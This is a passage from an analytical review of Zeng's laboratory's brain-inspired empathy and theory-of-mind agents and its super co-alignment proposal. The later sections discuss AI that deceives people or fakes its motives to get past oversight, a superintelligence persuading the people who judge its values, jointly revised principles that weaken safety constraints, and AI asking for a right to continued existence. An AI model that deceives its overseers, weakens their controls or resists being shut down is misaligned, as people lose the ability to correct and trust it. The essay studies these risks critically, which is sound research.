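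None of the layouts includes a person whose needs differ from the agent's, although the method depends on the two being alike. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies a related problem, in which each learning agent observes what the others do but sees only its own rewards. It separates estimating another's reward from deciding how to use the estimate, and it states a condition under which a model of one's own reward can approximate someone else's. A simple variation on the vat courtyard would add a person who is safe inside a vat but comes to harm outside it, and test whether the agent still breaks the vat open.

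Tong and colleagues concede that their environment is too simple to reflect how complicated human motives for altruism are in real social settings. They plan to study harder conflicts and to consider using large language models.

### Later work

Tong and colleagues revised the paper once, on 7 January 2025. No journal version, independent replication or further vat experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The most closely related work from the same laboratory, *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (2024), is a separate study of emotional empathy that first appeared two months before the vat paper. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) is a general proposal that discusses self-awareness and empathy as motives for AI.

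Tong has since turned to language models, mainly to measure how existing ones behave. The ACL Anthology lists three such papers from 2026 that Tong wrote with Zhao and Zeng. CogToM tests theory of mind in 22 models with more than 8,000 questions across 46 types of task, because earlier tests relied too heavily on false-belief tasks. ForesightSafety-SAGE tests language-model agents in 1,072 risky scenarios, and CogManip checks 1,000 conversations for psychological manipulation.

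## Zeng's programme for building moral AI

The vat agent values another's position by its own standards, but it cannot detect a mistaken belief or share a feeling. Yi Zeng's laboratory had already built models of both abilities. In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested their model on a humanoid robot in false-belief tasks. Later models from the laboratory used theory of mind and emotional empathy to make agents help one another. The laboratory shares spiking-network components and example programs through its open-source software, BrainCog.

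### Noticing what another agent cannot see

In *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) put a bystander and two pedestrians on a 7-by-7 grid. Walls block part of each agent's view, so a pedestrian may walk into someone it could not see. The bystander's network first infers what a pedestrian can see, excluding information only the bystander has. It then uses the pedestrian's recent moves to classify the pedestrian as reckless (heads straight for the goal), experienced (avoids anyone it can see) or cautious (also keeps away from walls). Finally, it predicts the pedestrian's next move and whether that move is safe.

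If the move looks dangerous, the bystander stops the pedestrian. This takes 10 points off the bystander's starting score of 50, while each step takes off 3 and a collision takes off 40. Over 100 random episodes with each type of pedestrian, these interventions clearly reduced the risk to reckless and experienced pedestrians but barely changed it for cautious ones. The bystander averaged 35.9 points with a reckless pedestrian and 37.8 with a cautious one, which is consistent with it intervening mainly when the pedestrian needs help.

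The bystander does not learn to care about pedestrians, however. Zhao and colleagues programmed it to help whenever its network predicted danger.

### Pain as a motive

Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, gave an agent a motive by first giving it something like pain. The agent predicts where each move will take it. After it hits a dangerous object its controls go wrong, so a command to go right may take it left. The model measures the damage by comparing the predicted and actual positions of the five corners of the agent's body:

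$$F=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left[\left(x_k^{\text{pred}}-x_k^{\text{actual}}\right)^2+\left(y_k^{\text{pred}}-y_k^{\text{actual}}\right)^2\right]$$

Any value above zero counts as pain, and the agent turns red. It sees its colour change while the units that caused it are still firing. A learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which adjusts a connection according to the order and timing of pulses, links the sight of red to those units. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another agent turn red activates the first agent's pain units.

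The linking units work like mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Other units fire only when the agent itself acts, so it can share another's pain without turning red. Feng and colleagues regard this as a basic ability to tell self from other.

They modelled the rescue on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. One agent waits in a safe zone while another gets hurt behind a wall. When the first agent happens to touch a switch, a passage opens, the injured agent escapes and recovers, and the shared pain stops. The first agent treats that relief as a reward and learns the shortest path to the switch. It has no other task, so it never has to choose between helping and getting something for itself.

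### When helping conflicts with the agent's own task

Feifei Zhao, Hui Feng, Haibo Tong and colleagues added that conflict in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, which they revised in November 2025. Signals again pass from perception through mirror units to emotion units. The emotion units then inhibit units that stand for dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain register whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The model computes

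$$\delta(t)=S(t)-P(t),\qquad P(t+1)=P(t)+0.2\,\delta(t),\qquad R_{\text{moral}}=R_{\text{self-task}}+30\,\delta(t)$$

where *S* is the firing rate of the dopamine units and *P* is the rate the model expected. Another agent's distress keeps *S* low. When the distress ends, *S* rises above *P* and the agent receives a reward. Unlike the vat agent, this one doesn't estimate what the other could still achieve. It also reacts only to distress it can perceive, so it would ignore someone who had not yet noticed the danger they were in.

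In the first of three test settings, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own goal. Another agent wanders through a danger zone and turns red when it gets into trouble, and the first agent can relieve it by going to a separate square. The researchers lowered the first agent's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion units, and measured it by how strongly those units fired. At 95% empathy, the trained agent helped in every episode. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below in none. An agent with full empathy turned back to help even when it was close to its own goal.

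The researchers describe helping as a duty, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress," which the program implements as a large reward for relieving that distress. They report that the agent begins to help when the empathic reward exceeds 47.3% of the total. If the agent's own goal is worth 10 points, relief must therefore be worth about 9. Agents with moderate empathy helped less often when the other was farther away. Distance hardly mattered at 80% empathy or more, but the grid was small, and a long enough detour would presumably outweigh any fixed reward.

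They also report that altruistic preference rises with empathy, as it does in human experiments. But they define altruistic preference as the empathic reward divided by the total reward, and the empathy setting largely determines the empathic reward. The correlation therefore follows from the definition, which makes it weak evidence that the model resembles people and less informative than the rescue counts.

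The second setting is a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift earns every agent 6 points but costs the one who clears it 4, so each agent would rather let another do the work. The researchers varied both empathy and how much of the grid each agent could see:

| Empathy level | Drifts cleared, full view | Drifts cleared, 5-by-5 view | Drifts cleared, 3-by-3 view |
|---|---|---|---|
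| 100% | 8.53 | 8.22 | 6.79 |
| 75% | 8.42 | 7.89 | 5.99 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 6.00 | 4.91 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Agents with 50% empathy did better when they could see less. The researchers suggest that these agents rely on others to clear the snow, and that a limited view makes this free-riding harder. In a separate test with two agents, an agent with 75% empathy cleared less snow when its partner had 100%, which also looks like free-riding.

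The spiking model cleared about twice as many drifts as a plain DQN (8.5 against 4.28). It also beat Empathic DQN (4.59), agents trained to dislike unequal rewards (6.2) and agents that shared their rewards (6.71). But the plain DQN, which has no empathy, cleared about fifteen times as many drifts as the spiking model did with its empathy set to zero. An agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points, so a selfish agent has a reason to clear one that nobody else will. The gap suggests that the two systems differ in how well they learn the game, so it is hard to say how much of the spiking model's lead over the other methods comes from empathy.

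For the third setting, the team used two small humanoid Nao robots. One robot learned to associate having its arm forcibly bent with pain, then called out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other's arm. The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so the first robot did not recognise the injury by sight.

### The case for a moral self

Zeng and fifteen coauthors turned this line of research into a general argument in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They first criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, calling it "very misleading" as a route to moral AI. Borrowing from the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, they say that an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training and acquires both from human data. They argue that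 feedback cannot teach it to tell the two apart, because that requires understanding and current systems only process information.

They argue that understanding requires thinking, and that a machine can think only if its designers build it on a sense of self. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Fear of separation and pleasure in company and approval helped sustain it. They conclude that an AI should first develop a self, including a sense of its body and of the effects of its actions, and then theory of mind and emotional empathy. They say developers should start while they can still control AI, much as parents teach a child. Human oversight would continue alongside these inner motives, with limits that the AI may not cross.

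### Whether feedback can teach understanding

If the first premise is right, a model that has learned approved answers without understanding them should fail in unfamiliar situations. Jin and Liu (2025), in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticise current alignment methods and also recommend drawing on psychology.

Recent work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, partly supports the prediction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. But when they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its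 own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to almost zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

These results count against the idea that training from outside can teach only isolated answers. Some of what the training taught carried over to very different situations, without anyone first building in a self or a model of pain. Zeng and his coauthors could reply that good behaviour still isn't understanding. They would keep their philosophical claim but lose the practical reason for accepting it, which was that systems without understanding would fail in situations that matter.

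### Whether understanding others requires a self

Zeng and his coauthors cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to support the link between thinking and a self. Descartes inferred with certainty that he existed from the fact that he was thinking, but this does not imply that a machine needs a sense of self before it can think.

It is easier to defend a more modest version of the premise, that an agent that has been hurt can use its own experience to recognise another's pain, as the laboratory's agents do. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), an outside review, describes brain-inspired models as the best placed to include such a simulation of the self.

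Language models provide some evidence on whether the two abilities must go together. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), researchers suppressed the internal signals that lead models to refuse unsafe requests. The models became more willing to attribute a mind to themselves but did no better at theory of mind. The results of *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) are less clear. Initially, every model did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when researchers suppressed its claims to be conscious, but the pattern changed with each new release. However, a model's statements about its own mind are a poor proxy for the self Zeng describes, which grows out of a body and its experiences.

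Some researchers think that giving an AI a self would itself be dangerous. *AwarenessBench* (2026) advises against training language models exclusively for awareness and recommends improving their other abilities without giving the models a lasting model of themselves. Zeng's group, by contrast, would deliberately build an AI with a self because it expects such a system to also learn to care about others.

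### Whether empathy makes agents good

Some evidence from humans links shared feeling to altruism. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, researchers scanned people who had helped strangers at a cost to themselves. These altruists' brains represented their own pain and a stranger's pain more similarly than other people's brains did. The difference for pain disappeared when the researchers asked everyone to empathise, so the altruists may differ more in how readily they share pain than in their ability to share it.

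Even if care for offspring produced morality in mammals, machines might acquire it another way. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, found that language models did well on tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on emotional empathy. Yet in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, gave up part of their reward for the good of the group, while others acted in their own interest. None of these models had the laboratory's circuit of mirror and dopamine units, so altruistic behaviour does not seem to require it, although we can't judge from these results how stable the behaviour would be under pressure.

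Empathy can also lead to unfair decisions. In the revised emotional-empathy paper, the laboratory concedes that empathy may bias decisions towards relatives or members of one's own group, and that moral judgement also involves values such as fairness and loyalty. This bias is awkward for the evolutionary premise, because a morality that began with care for one's own young would be expected to favour those close by. The laboratory leaves the problem to future work, and none of its experiments makes an agent choose between helping someone similar to itself and a stranger.

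A caring agent is also easy to exploit. One test added an agent that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent made 124 genuine rescues and 63 useless ones, and it reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had it check whether the other agent's surroundings matched what had hurt the empathic agent before. The useless rescues stopped, and it reached its goal in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect and that a more sophisticated deceiver would be harder to stop.

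Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, met the same weakness from a different direction. Active inference is a theory that explains perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. Their agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. An agent values an outcome at

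$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own payoff}+\lambda\times\text{partner's payoff}$$

Agents that learned to predict their partners but had λ set to zero never cooperated with each other. With λ at 0.6, pairs cooperated in 95% of rounds. But against a selfish partner, the empathic agent lost by about 5 points a round and kept cooperating. It kept cooperating because, when the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the empathic agent and defecting is worth only 1. Predicting the betrayal doesn't help, because the designers fix λ and so decide how much the agent cares, as in the vat method.

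### Oversight and the evidence from small worlds

Theory of mind helps an AI work out what people want, but can also help it deceive them. Zeng and his coauthors raise this objection and cite evidence that language models can already create false beliefs in other agents. In response, they propose combining firm constraints, an ability to share others' feelings and real-time human oversight. But they argue that human oversight will become inadequate for a superintelligence, which is one of their main reasons for wanting AI to have inner motives. If those motives turned out to be weak or faked, the flaw would be hardest to detect in a superintelligence, where it would matter most. Starting early gives developers time to test the motives, but they would still need a way to tell real concern from a good imitation.

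The proposal presents the vat and emotional-empathy papers as first demonstrations of moral intuition and reasoning. That is a strong claim for experiments on small grids, where agents have few possible actions and the designers choose what counts as distress and how much value to place on relieving it. A language model has no colour that turns red to show distress, and the people it talks to may want incompatible things.

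*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) identified empathy almost perfectly from the internal activity of three language models, including one trained to remove its safety guardrails. That might give the laboratory a starting point, but a model can represent empathy without acting on it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added to the group's tests a framework for evaluating the risks of advanced models, but the group does not seem to have built either empathy mechanism into a language model.

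### Revising values together

As the last step in their argument, Zeng and his coauthors propose that people and superintelligent systems revise their values together, which they call super co-alignment. They see no good reason why a superintelligence should keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. Super co-alignment would begin only once AI had reached human-level general intelligence, because weaker systems could not take part as partners.

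They draw on principles for symbiosis that Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun published in 2025. Under these principles, humans should respect life, show empathy, respect an AI's privacy and adapt their laws. Advanced AI should be altruistic and safe, avoid misunderstanding humans and accept mechanisms that constrain it. Both sides should respect each other's autonomy, tolerate different kinds of intelligence and build mutual trust.

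Jointly revised values could drift from human interests, and Zeng and his coauthors admit that nothing guarantees harmony. They want a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric", and their oversight scheme leaves the final decision to people. But they call the principles an initial design that humans and AI should keep revising. Those principles include the clauses on safety and constraint, so a later revision could weaken the protections meant to keep the process safe.

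Zeng and his colleagues suggest that AI could learn from how human morality has progressed and try to predict how it will change next. Someone would still have to judge which changes were progress, and a superintelligence with an excellent theory of mind would be very good at persuading whoever made that judgement.
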